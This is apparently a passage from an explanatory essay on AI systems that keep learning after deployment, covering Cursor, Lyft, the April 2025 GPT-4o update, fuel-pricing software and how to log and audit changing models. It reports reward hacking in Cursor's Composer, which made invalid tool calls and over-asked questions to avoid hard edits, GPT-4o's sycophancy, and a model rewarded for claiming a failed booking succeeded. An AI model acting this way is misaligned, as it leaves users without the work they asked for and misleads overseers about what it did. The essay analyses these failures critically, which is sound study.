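Most developers of language models train on fixed data and release a named model every few months, as Jain (2025) noted in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is the best-documented exception. It reported updating both Tab, its completion model, and Composer, the model behind its coding agent, several times a day. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has since bought the company and trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. But it launched Grok 4.5 in July as a numbered version, as most developers do, according to Axios'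 *Scoop* (2026).

The evidence that an earlier Grok model learned from use is weak. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on an online shop's blog, claims that Grok 4.20 improved every week from real-world usage in early 2026. The post repeats Musk's statement that major upgrades were arriving weekly, which would also be true if engineers released a new version each week.

OpenAI's disclosures are firmer evidence that a chatbot's weights can change while its name stays the same. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT without renaming it, and did not proactively announce the April 2025 update. No laboratory appears to have published a similar account of the chatbots in use in late 2026, so their users can't tell whether the weights change between announced versions.

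Smaller companies are starting to sell continual learning as a service. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees. Its customers connect an open model to their own applications and collect feedback on the model's work, and the platform retrains the model automatically. Named clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use the platform to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. The founders say people keep control of the training. The client list doesn't show how often clients retrain their models or how many people use the retrained models.

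Models that edit their own weights were still confined to the laboratory. According to The Rio Times, the preprint described in the first section calls for a person to approve every model produced this way, and the three smaller models tested either made no edit or made edits that damaged them.

Update intervals vary widely among the documented systems, as the table shows. The companies reported these intervals, which may have changed since.

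| System | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft's driver matching (from 2021) | Estimated value of a driver at each place and time | Every few seconds |
| Cursor Tab (2025) | Model weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer (2026) | Model weights | As often as every 5 hours |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (2024–25) | Model weights | Five major updates in about a year |

A company can also train new models often but rarely release one. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for a Copilot feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. It tests each one offline and has its own engineers use it, then tries only the most promising on a small share of real requests.

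### Cursor Tab

Tab predicts what a programmer will do next. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. It shows a suggestion only if its confidence is high enough.

Jain explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion when p is above 25% and showing nothing when it is below. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can suggest further edits elsewhere in the code.

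Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The calculation is valid only for actions the current model chose. Before the next update, Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint and watch how users react, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The gradient formula leaves out any effect the model has on the situations users are in. But an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code in Tab's next input. Tab's training therefore resembles retraining in the theory of performative prediction. If the training settled, the model would be stable but not necessarily the best one.

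Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes leave the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49, so Tab would interrupt programmers less often.

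The model could have achieved much of this without getting better at predicting code. If the old model had only dropped 21 of every 100 suggestions, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, its acceptance rate would have risen from 30% to almost 37%, a relative increase of 22%. This isn't a criticism of the method, since Cursor's stated aim was to teach the model when not to make a suggestion. But the acceptance rate is a poor independent measure of success, because the reward is built from acceptances.

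GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how a heavy focus on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures too, including how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. Cursor's reward takes the size of a suggestion into account, which may reduce the problem.

### Composer's five-hour loop

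Cursor's coding model, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulation can reproduce the computer quite well but not the person directing the work, so Cursor also trains Composer on real use.

Each cycle starts with a checkpoint in live use. Software in the editor records how users respond to it, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then updates all the model's weights and runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regression, the new checkpoint goes live. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the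 model being trained.

In an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. These results come from the company, which gives no sample sizes, error margins or starting rates. The improvements are modest. If they are relative changes and 10% of requests previously led to a dissatisfied message, about 9.7% would do so now.

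As with Tab, the measures of success are similar to what training may have rewarded. Cursor bases part of the reward on the model's edits and takes its signals from users' reactions, but it doesn't publish the full formula. A model can also raise the share of its edits that users keep by attempting only easy ones.

Composer learned to avoid difficult work in two ways, one of which involved invalid tool calls. When the model calls a tool, such as a command to read a file, the call is sometimes invalid. Cursor at first discarded these examples from training, so they never brought a negative reward, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Training probably made valid attempts at hard tasks less likely whenever they failed, which made invalid calls more likely because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid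 calls as negative examples.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised.

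Tab's reward has the same feature, since making no suggestion earns exactly zero. The incentive produced the behaviour the company wanted in Tab, because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. It was damaging in Composer, where a programmer who has asked for an edit gets nothing done until it arrives.

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking than simulation does, because every part of the system that collects data and calculates rewards can contain a loophole. They argue that real users also make a hack harder to sustain, because they complain when their work isn't done. This argument is convincing for missing edits, but less so for a security hole, which a user may accept without noticing, or for flattery, which a user may enjoy. The simulated users in the previous section rewarded a model for claiming that a failed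 booking had succeeded.

The loop also depends on users responding quickly. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, well within a five-hour cycle, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. If a user returned after six hours, the feedback would apply to a checkpoint that Cursor had already replaced. Cursor would then have to release checkpoints less often or train on older data, and it says older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues say they are adapting the loop to this less frequent feedback, which should also be more informative because the user judges a finished task.

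### Lyft's matching system

Lyft's system learns something much simpler than a language model does. It estimates how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023, *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*). If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am and one earns $300 and the other $150, the value of that place and time is the average, $225.

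The system uses these values to judge trips. Suppose a driver's value is $225 in Oakland, and a ride from there pays $45 and ends where the value is $200. The ride is then worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20 more than the driver could otherwise expect. A $35 ride to a place with a value of $230 is worth $40 more, so the system ranks it higher despite the lower fare. The real calculation also accounts for cancellations and gives less weight to later earnings. Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting riders and available drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total worth.

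The system then updates the values based on the outcomes. After the $45 ride, the evidence for Oakland's value is $45 + $200 = $245. With a learning rate of 0.05, the system moves its estimate 5% of the way from $225 to $245, which gives $226. When a driver waits without a ride, the system slightly lowers the value of that place.

Each match also moves a driver, which changes how scarce drivers are across the city. This feedback should mostly correct itself. If the system overvalues an area, it sends drivers there, they wait longer for rides, and the estimate falls. The system also tracked changes it didn't cause. In Miami, driver values began the week of New Year's Eve at about the previous week's level, rose when demand went up and drivers became scarce, and returned to about the previous week's level in the last two days.

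Lyft tested the new system with a switchback experiment, which turns the system on and off for everyone in a region. An ordinary A/B test would have given misleading results, because giving the new system to half the riders would have redistributed drivers across the whole city and changed the service for the other half too. In a simplified version of the design, a random draw decides whether the system is on in the first hour, the second hour gets the opposite setting, and the following week reverses both. Lyft discarded the data around each switch, when the effects of both settings overlapped.

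The market took two to three hours to settle after the new system came on, so Lyft needed test periods longer than four hours. That left fewer periods to compare, and the experiment ran for a month in all the company's regions. Engineers also need to know this settling time before separating fast learning from a slower system, as in adaptive control.

During the experiment, ride requests that Lyft could not match with a driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the revenue gain at more than $30 million a year, and it introduced the system everywhere in late 2021.

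Behdin and colleagues present these results as evidence for continual learning. The experiment is well designed, but it compared the new system with Lyft's previous matching method, not with the same system using frozen driver values. Some of the benefit must come from taking future earnings into account at all, which a system retrained weekly could also do. To isolate the benefit of updating every few seconds, Lyft would have had to alternate between live and frozen driver values.

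A switchback experiment also can't detect slow changes. If drivers gradually changed their working hours or neighbourhoods in response to the new matches, they would do so in both the on and off periods, so comparing the periods would not reveal the change.

Lyft reduced the risk by keeping the learner simple. The learner represents a driver's value as a weighted sum of factors such as location, time of day and type of vehicle. Lyft rejected deep learning because it considered a neural network too opaque for such a critical part of the business. Even so, an early version did not account for some complications of the market and recommended worse matches in a significant number of cases. Other teams also had to coordinate with the project, because the system learns from any change they make to prices or incentives.

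### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

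An invented example shows how a moderate change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer earns the higher reward, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then reinforces flattery over honesty wherever they conflict, even though user ratings are still the smaller part of the reward.

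Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of ability and behaviour looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI weighed the good test results against the expert testers' concerns and decided to release the model.

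The A/B test could hardly have settled the question. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of honesty, those ratings would still have improved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

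OpenAI afterwards promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

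ChatGPT and its users formed a feedback loop, even though GPT-4o did not change between updates. Users rated ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI trained a new model partly on those ratings and released it to the same population of users. Each release was one round of retraining, with a large change to the model and a long wait between rounds. Had OpenAI kept the new model and trained again on its ratings, the next version might have flattered people more. OpenAI rolled the model back after one bad update, so nobody knows whether its behavior would have settled or grown worse over further rounds.

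Long intervals between updates made the rollback easier. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to recognise the problem, and it had a known good version to restore. A product on a five-hour cycle could release nine or ten more checkpoints in that time, each trained on data from the faulty ones before it.

The chatbot Tay is the best-known earlier failure of this sort. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and other offensive messages. Tay may be weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests, because some of the messages only repeated what users had asked it to repeat. Its users were also deliberately trying to corrupt it, whereas ordinary approval was enough to cause the failure in OpenAI's case.

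### Pricing software at German fuel stations

The evidence on German fuel prices comes from outside the companies. Since August 2013, fuel stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Automatic pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. It sets a price based on a station's past sales, its rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather, then uses the resulting sales to adjust later prices. Vendors say most of their customers let it run without human intervention.

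*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first empirical analysis of how widespread adoption of pricing software affected competition. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil price shocks, and how it responded to local weather shocks. They counted a station as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

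Adopters might also differ from other stations in ways that affect profit, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable, a factor that influences whether a station adopts but should have no other effect on its margin. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters can subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever each station's circumstances.

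In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used only three habits and classified more stations as adopters. The two versions give different estimates of the average effect, but nearly the same estimate of the effect when all local rivals adopt.

| | 2021 version | Version accepted by the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Stations classified as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
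| Average rise in margins after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every local station adopted | about 38% (two stations) | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

Where only one of two local rivals adopted the software, margins did not change. In the 2021 version, adoption by both raised the average price by about 4 cents a litre, or 2 euros for a 50-litre tank. The software also did not raise margins significantly at stations with no local competitor. If the software had only predicted demand better, those stations should have profited too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

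In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which looks like learning. Stations in these markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Calvano and colleagues' simulated pricing programs learned a similar response.

But nobody observed the software learning. The researchers could see prices but not the programs that set them, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in a first draft that they did not know the exact specifications of the leading product. They also couldn't tell whether two neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, a shared vendor could have coordinated their prices without either program learning to do so. The year's delay might reflect vendors adjusting their software, or managers gradually coming to trust it. The researchers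 also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any brand or vendor.

Whatever the mechanism, an operator who monitored only its own station would have seen nothing wrong, because margins were higher and undercutting the neighbour was no longer profitable.

### What happens to models that don't update

Models that don't keep learning in deployment can also become less accurate. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested how the frozen models performed over time. Performance got worse in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

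The 128 results are not independent, since four models shared each dataset and the same change in the data could harm all four. The 91% is also only the share of combinations that degraded, not a measure of whether the loss would matter to a user. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a frozen model as the safe default for tasks like these. Lyft faced this problem suddenly in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for rides and then left many cities short of drivers for a long time. This was one reason Lyft built a system that learns continuously.

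These models estimated quantities in a changing world. A frozen chatbot ages differently, because its knowledge becomes outdated but it stays as likely to flatter or refuse as it was when tested. When OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o, users lost the withdrawn update's more recent data, but that mattered much less than getting rid of the sycophancy.

Knowing that frozen models become outdated also isn't enough to decide how often to update them. An operator choosing between monthly retraining with tests before each release and updates every five hours would need to compare the harm from a month of outdated predictions with the harm from updates that nobody had time to examine. None of the studies here measured both harms.

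### Which failures become public

OpenAI's failure became public because the change was large, sudden and visible to hundreds of millions of people. A slower change could have gone unnoticed, since small shifts in behavior, like small losses of ability, can accumulate over many updates without showing up in any one test. A product updated every five hours would go through 100 updates in three weeks, and users might adjust to the change as it happened.

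Cursor found Composer's falling edit rate because it was already plotting that rate. Its account can't include any loophole that left the plotted measures unchanged. Companies also have reasons to publish successes. Cursor's posts promote its products, and Lyft would have had less reason to describe a matching system it tried and abandoned. The known cases are therefore skewed toward conspicuous failures and presentable successes, so the ratio of failures to successes among them is weak evidence of how often deployed learners drift.

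The fuel study partly avoids this problem because it did not depend on a company reporting a failure or on customers noticing one. Motorists paying 4 cents more per litre would probably have attributed the increase to oil prices. The researchers could detect the change only because German law had required every station to report its prices since before the software was introduced.

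## What logs can and cannot show about a changing system

Outsiders could use the German price records to detect a rise in margins, but not to determine what the pricing programs had learned from or what a lower price would have earned. An operator that keeps fuller logs can find out more if it records the right details at the time.

### What an operator needs to record

Research on judging decisions from logs usually assumes that each record has four parts, which *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) lists as the context, the action, its propensity and the feedback. That may be enough if the system stays the same, but if it changes, the operator also needs to know which version acted and how that version was produced.

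| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Version that acted | Whether a change in behaviour began with an update |
| Full input, including stored memory and standing instructions | Whether another version would have acted differently in the same case |
| Output | What the system actually did |
| Propensity | How well a different way of choosing would have worked |
| Later outcome and its date | Whether the action succeeded |
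| Data and settings behind each update | What a version learned from |
| Test results at release | Whether the operator could have known of a fault |

Suppose CodeBot complies with a harmful request two months after its release. The cause could be its original training, what it learned in deployment, or the interaction between them, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. If the operator has kept the full input and every checkpoint, it can run that input on the version it first tested and on the current one. If only the current version complies, the behaviour began with some update in between. A five-hour cycle produces about 290 checkpoints in two months, but the operator can find such an update in nine steps by testing the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time. Each step takes several attempts, because language models normally choose their words partly at random.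 The test results for that update show whether the tests missed the change or the operator released the version despite it.

### Judging a policy the system did not follow

Suppose a system chose between options A and B in 1,000 rounds, showing B at random with probability 0.1. It showed B in 100 rounds, and B succeeded in 30 of them. To estimate how often B would succeed if the system always showed it, the operator weights each of those 100 rounds by 1/0.1 = 10, since each stands in for ten rounds, and weights the others by zero. The estimate is 30 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.30.

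The estimate is less precise than one from a direct trial. In any one round, the weighted result is 10 with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and zero otherwise, so its variance is 100 × 0.03 − 0.3² = 2.91. Over 1,000 rounds, the standard error is √(2.91/1,000), or about 0.05, compared with about 0.014 if the system had shown B all 1,000 times. The log would need about 14,000 rounds to be as precise. But the same log can be used to evaluate many policies. For example, if A succeeded in 180 of its 900 rounds, a policy that showed each option half the time would have succeeded in about 25% of rounds.

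Here the operator could have divided 30 by 100. Weighting becomes necessary when the propensity varies, as it does in a system that keeps updating. Suppose that in the next 1,000 rounds an updated version shows B with probability 0.3, and B succeeds in 150 of 300 showings. B's success rate was 30% in the first period and 50% in the second, so the average is 40%. Weighting each round by its own propensity gives this average, but pooling all 400 showings gives 45% because most of them came from the second period. An operator that didn't record the propensities can try to estimate them afterwards, but any errors carry over into the estimated success rate. If it guessed 0.08 for the first period instead of 0.1, its estimate of B's success rate for that period would be 37.5% instead of 30%.

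In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) applied this method to advertising on the search engine Bing. They illustrate the need for randomisation with a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones. Surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive treatment in 83%, yet surgery did better for both small and large stones. Doctors had mostly used the less invasive treatment for small stones, which are easier to treat. Reweighting the results to the same mix of stones gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the alternative. This correction works only if the two groups of patients differed in no other relevant way. When a system chooses at random with a known probability, no hidden difference can explain the result.

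For the Bing test, the researchers randomised the minimum score an advertisement needed to appear above the search results. They multiplied this minimum by a random factor, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, on 22 million result pages over five weeks. From this log they estimated what would have happened with other minimum scores. Results from a separate share of traffic, with the minimum lowered by about 18%, closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

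### Gaps in the log

If a system never showed an option, its logs contain no evidence about that option, and calculating the importance weight would require dividing by zero. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes this problem for new options. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) examines it in systems that always make the same choice in the same situation. *DOLCE* (2025) offers a partial remedy by also using the context of earlier interactions, because an option that never appears in the current context may still have had a chance of appearing given an earlier one. The method needs further assumptions about how past and present contexts affect the outcome.

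A milder form of the problem occurs when the system has shown some options very rarely, because a few records with huge weights can then dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues discard the records with the largest weights and calculate how much of the new policy's behaviour this leaves out. If it leaves out 5%, the true success rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the estimate. The operator would have to try the rare options more often, because collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help.

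How the system randomises therefore matters as much as how long it randomises. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a proposed policy that would use only the ten best. A system that picked items uniformly would show one of those ten only once, on average, in 1,000 rounds. Logging that concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated rewards evaluated the policy as accurately with 1,000 observations as uniform logging did with 100,000. But such a log contains nothing about the other 9,990 items. The paper also shows that uniform randomisation is the safest choice when the operator knows neither the rewards nor the policy it will later want to judge. An operator whose users' tastes change is partly in that position, since next year's ten best items may be different.

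Weighting also works poorly for long text. A language model's probability of giving an answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a new version makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 2% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. Even a small update can therefore make the operator's estimate depend on a handful of conversations.

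Missing outcomes can bias an estimate even when the propensities are correct. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimates can be biased when the reason an outcome is missing is related to the outcome itself. In the first example, suppose half of the 70 users for whom B failed left before their outcomes were recorded. The log would contain 30 successes and 35 failures, so B would appear to succeed 46% of the time instead of 30%.

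### Reactions that haven't happened yet

The main limit of Bottou and colleagues' method, which they acknowledge, is that it estimates how the system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They randomised individual page views, so no user or advertiser experienced a consistently different system to react to.

For the recommender in the first section that kept promoting genre A, a log with a few random showings of genre B would give a correct estimate of 30% for the click rate on the next showing. But users who had got used to B would click on it 70% of the time, so the estimate would be 40 percentage points too low for a policy of always showing B. A larger log would only make the operator more confident in that estimate.

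For gradual changes, Bottou and colleagues propose estimating how a very small adjustment would shift the balance between the system and its advertisers. This method accounts for advertisers' reactions, but it assumes that they have settled on the bids that serve them best, and it doesn't extend to large changes.

A direct trial can also mislead if the system learns from the trial's own data. Suppose a company gives half its users a new recommender that promotes recent videos. If the old and new versions learn from one shared log, these users' clicks on those videos also train the old version, as *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains. The old version may then improve because of the new one, and the trial would understate the difference between them. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) found evidence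 of this bias in a large test on a global recommender.

Training each version only on its own users' data reduces the bias but leaves each with less data. A version tested on 1% of users would train on about 1% of the data and might look worse for that reason alone. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead proposes keeping the shared data and weighting each record by how likely the version being trained would have been to produce it. Both approaches require a log that identifies which version produced each record.

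### Estimating feedback strength from successive models

An operator that has saved its past models can sometimes measure feedback without randomising anything. In Hardt's analysis of retraining without regularisation, each new model equals a·signal + b·(old model). Subtracting one update equation from the next cancels the signal, so each change in the model is b times the previous change.

Suppose three successive models make average predictions of 10, 16 and 19.6 on the same set of cases. The average rises by 6 and then by 3.6, so b = 3.6/6 = 0.6. The part that doesn't depend on the model is 16 − 0.6 × 10 = 10, and the resting point is 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25. The operator can move straight to that point instead of approaching it through many retrainings. If training includes a penalty δ, the ratio of the changes is b/(1 + δ), so the operator has to multiply that ratio by 1 + δ to get b.

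The estimate is most reliable while the model is still changing. Close to the resting point, the three averages might be 24.9, 24.94 and 24.964. The ratio is still 0.6, but an error of 0.02 in either direction in the last average would change it to 0.1 or 1.1.

The method also fails if the world drifts between updates, because the signal then no longer cancels. In the example, suppose the part that doesn't depend on the model rises from 10 to 12 before the second update. The third average is then 12 + 0.6 × 16 = 21.6, so the changes are 6 and 5.6. The operator would calculate a feedback strength of 0.93 and a resting point of 100, when the true values are 0.6 and 30.

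Drift can look exactly like feedback in the logs. If b is zero but drift moves the average outcome to 16 in one period and 19.6 in the next, the models again predict 10, 16 and 19.6, and the operator again concludes that b is 0.6. Further retrainings provide a partial check, because without drift the ratio of successive changes in the predictions should stay at 0.6. A constant ratio doesn't prove feedback, though, since changes caused by drift can also shrink by the same factor each period.

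### Drift detectors

A drift detector compares recent data with earlier data and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Some detectors compare inputs, and others compare the model's errors. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares each year's loans with the previous year's. For numerical features, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of last year's borrowers earned less than $50,000, 52% of this year's do, and no other income level gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.12.

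Comparing neighbouring periods can miss slow drift. If the statistic is 0.02 between each year and the next, it never reaches a threshold of 0.05, even though the distributions ten years apart may differ by as much as 0.2. An operator can avoid this by also comparing each period with the data from the original release.

Suppose a system's daily score normally has a standard deviation of 1 point, and its average then falls permanently by 2 points. An alarm sounds on any day when the score is below the old average by more than a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the average time it takes to detect the fall.

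| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay before a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 44 days | 2 days |
| 3 points | 2 years | 6 days |
| 4 points | 86 years | 44 days |

Watching more scores produces more false alarms. With 100 independent scores and a threshold of 3 points, one would occur about every eight days.

Some drift alarms can be handled without retraining the model. Rahman and Tabassum tested rules that corrected the model's probabilities when drift was moderate and retrained it only when drift was severe. On 1.35 million loans, the rule they selected reduced the cost of interventions by about 73% compared with retraining every year, and performance fluctuated less. However, they set the costs themselves, and they chose thresholds using the same nine years of data they used to compare the rules. A lender choosing thresholds in advance would probably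 do worse.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the system caused the change. In simulations by Gower-Winter and colleagues, a detection method called ADWIN, which compares inputs, usually picked up the shift that a model's own predictions had caused, but it would have responded to outside drift in the same way. Another method, DDM, monitors for rising error and never detected the feedback, because self-fulfilling predictions don't necessarily increase error and in these tests could reduce it. The researchers also found that feedback has to be detected before the loop settles, because after that the data stop changing, even though the system still determines what they look like.

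*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) found that drifts with different causes leave different patterns in simulated data. These patterns could help an operator decide what to investigate. But the simulations started from a known causal structure, which the operator of a real system would first have to work out.

### Randomised holdouts

A randomised holdout can separate the two kinds of drift because it gives the operator a comparison group outside the loop. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a certain complication before it introduces a risk score to guide treatment. A year later, the rate is 7% among scored patients and 12% in a randomly chosen group left unscored. Outside drift has raised the underlying risk by 2 percentage points, and treatment guided by the score now prevents 5 complications per 100 patients. Without the holdout, the hospital would see only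 a fall from 10% to 7%. It might conclude that its patients had become healthier, and if it refitted the score to their data, fewer of them would be recommended for treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues analyse this problem in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), using a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Women with high scores can take aspirin, which reduces their risk by about 37%. If the hospital retrained the score on women who took aspirin, the score would underestimate the risk for similar women who don't take it. Retraining only on women who had a score but received no aspirin wouldn't solve the problem, since doctors would have withheld aspirin because those women's risk was low.

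A small holdout produces an inaccurate new score, but a large one leaves more women without the benefit of the current score. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the researchers estimated that the best size was 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. They used synthetic data because they didn't have the original patient data, so these figures are more an illustration of the method than a recommendation.

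They also prove that the relative advantage of a holdout grows with the population. Under their assumptions, which include gradual drift, the total loss from an imperfect score grows in proportion to the population if the operator never updates the score or updates it on treated patients. With a well-chosen holdout, the total loss grows only with the population to the power 2/3, so a population eight times as large has four times the loss.

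Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to use a holdout, because everyone then gets an inaccurate score. That argument is strongest where care without the score is already good. They accept that a holdout is impossible where not even one person can go without a score. Patients may reasonably object that an average benefit to the population doesn't compensate the people who receive worse care.

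The comparison also fails if the system affects the holdout. Doctors may learn what the score tends to flag and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. In a market, the holdout may not be separate from the rest, so Lyft switched its matching system on and off for whole regions.

For a product that learns continuously, an operator could give a random 1% of users a frozen checkpoint. Changes in those users' results would mostly reflect changes outside the system, and the gap between them and other users would show the effect of the updates. The frozen version can still influence its own users, so this design measures only what continued learning adds, not all feedback between the system and its users.

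### Logs that become training data

A system that keeps learning is trained on its own log, so gaps in the log can change its behaviour, whereas gaps in a frozen system's log can only mislead the people who read it. For example, Cursor left Composer's invalid tool calls out of training, and the model learned to make such calls when it was likely to fail.

The system also influences what enters the log. A lender sees whether borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have done so. If its model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, retraining on the log can't correct the mistake, just as the police patrols discovered no crimes where they never went. Lending to a small random share of rejected applicants would supply the missing data, though some of them would default. The lender would also have to record the probability of making each of these loans and weight the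 loans accordingly, or they would count for too little in the next update.

Safety tests need their own label in the log, so that the operator can keep the test questions out of the training data.

### Proposals for mandatory update logs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learned in deployment, so that investigators can later analyse how its behaviour changed. The proposal does not say how long companies should keep these logs or who could read them. Some laws already require logs of a system's actions, as the next section discusses, but these do not record what the system learned from each update.

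A large company can afford to store its requests and checkpoints. If each of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests took up 10 kilobytes, a year of requests would fill about 1.5 petabytes. Saving a checkpoint every five hours would add about 350 terabytes a year for a model with 100 billion two-byte weights. Smaller companies could keep every tenth checkpoint, but they could then date a change in behaviour only to within about two days.

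Privacy is a more serious objection, because the most informative records are often the most private. Inputs to a chatbot may describe a user's illness, and inputs to a coding assistant may contain a company's secrets. One compromise is to delete the conversations after a few months but keep checkpoints, version numbers and test results for years. Investigators could still find out when a behaviour began, but not which conversations caused it. Deleting the conversations also may not remove their contents from the saved weights.

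Even a complete log may not explain a change. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training on harmless instructions weakened a model's refusals, and a reviewer who read all those instructions would have found nothing objectionable. To identify a cause, investigators would have to return to the checkpoint before the change, repeat the update without the suspected data and compare the results. This is practical for one bad update but harder when a behaviour has built up over a thousand small ones. Without the removed batch, users would have been reacting to a different model, so the later data would have changed too.

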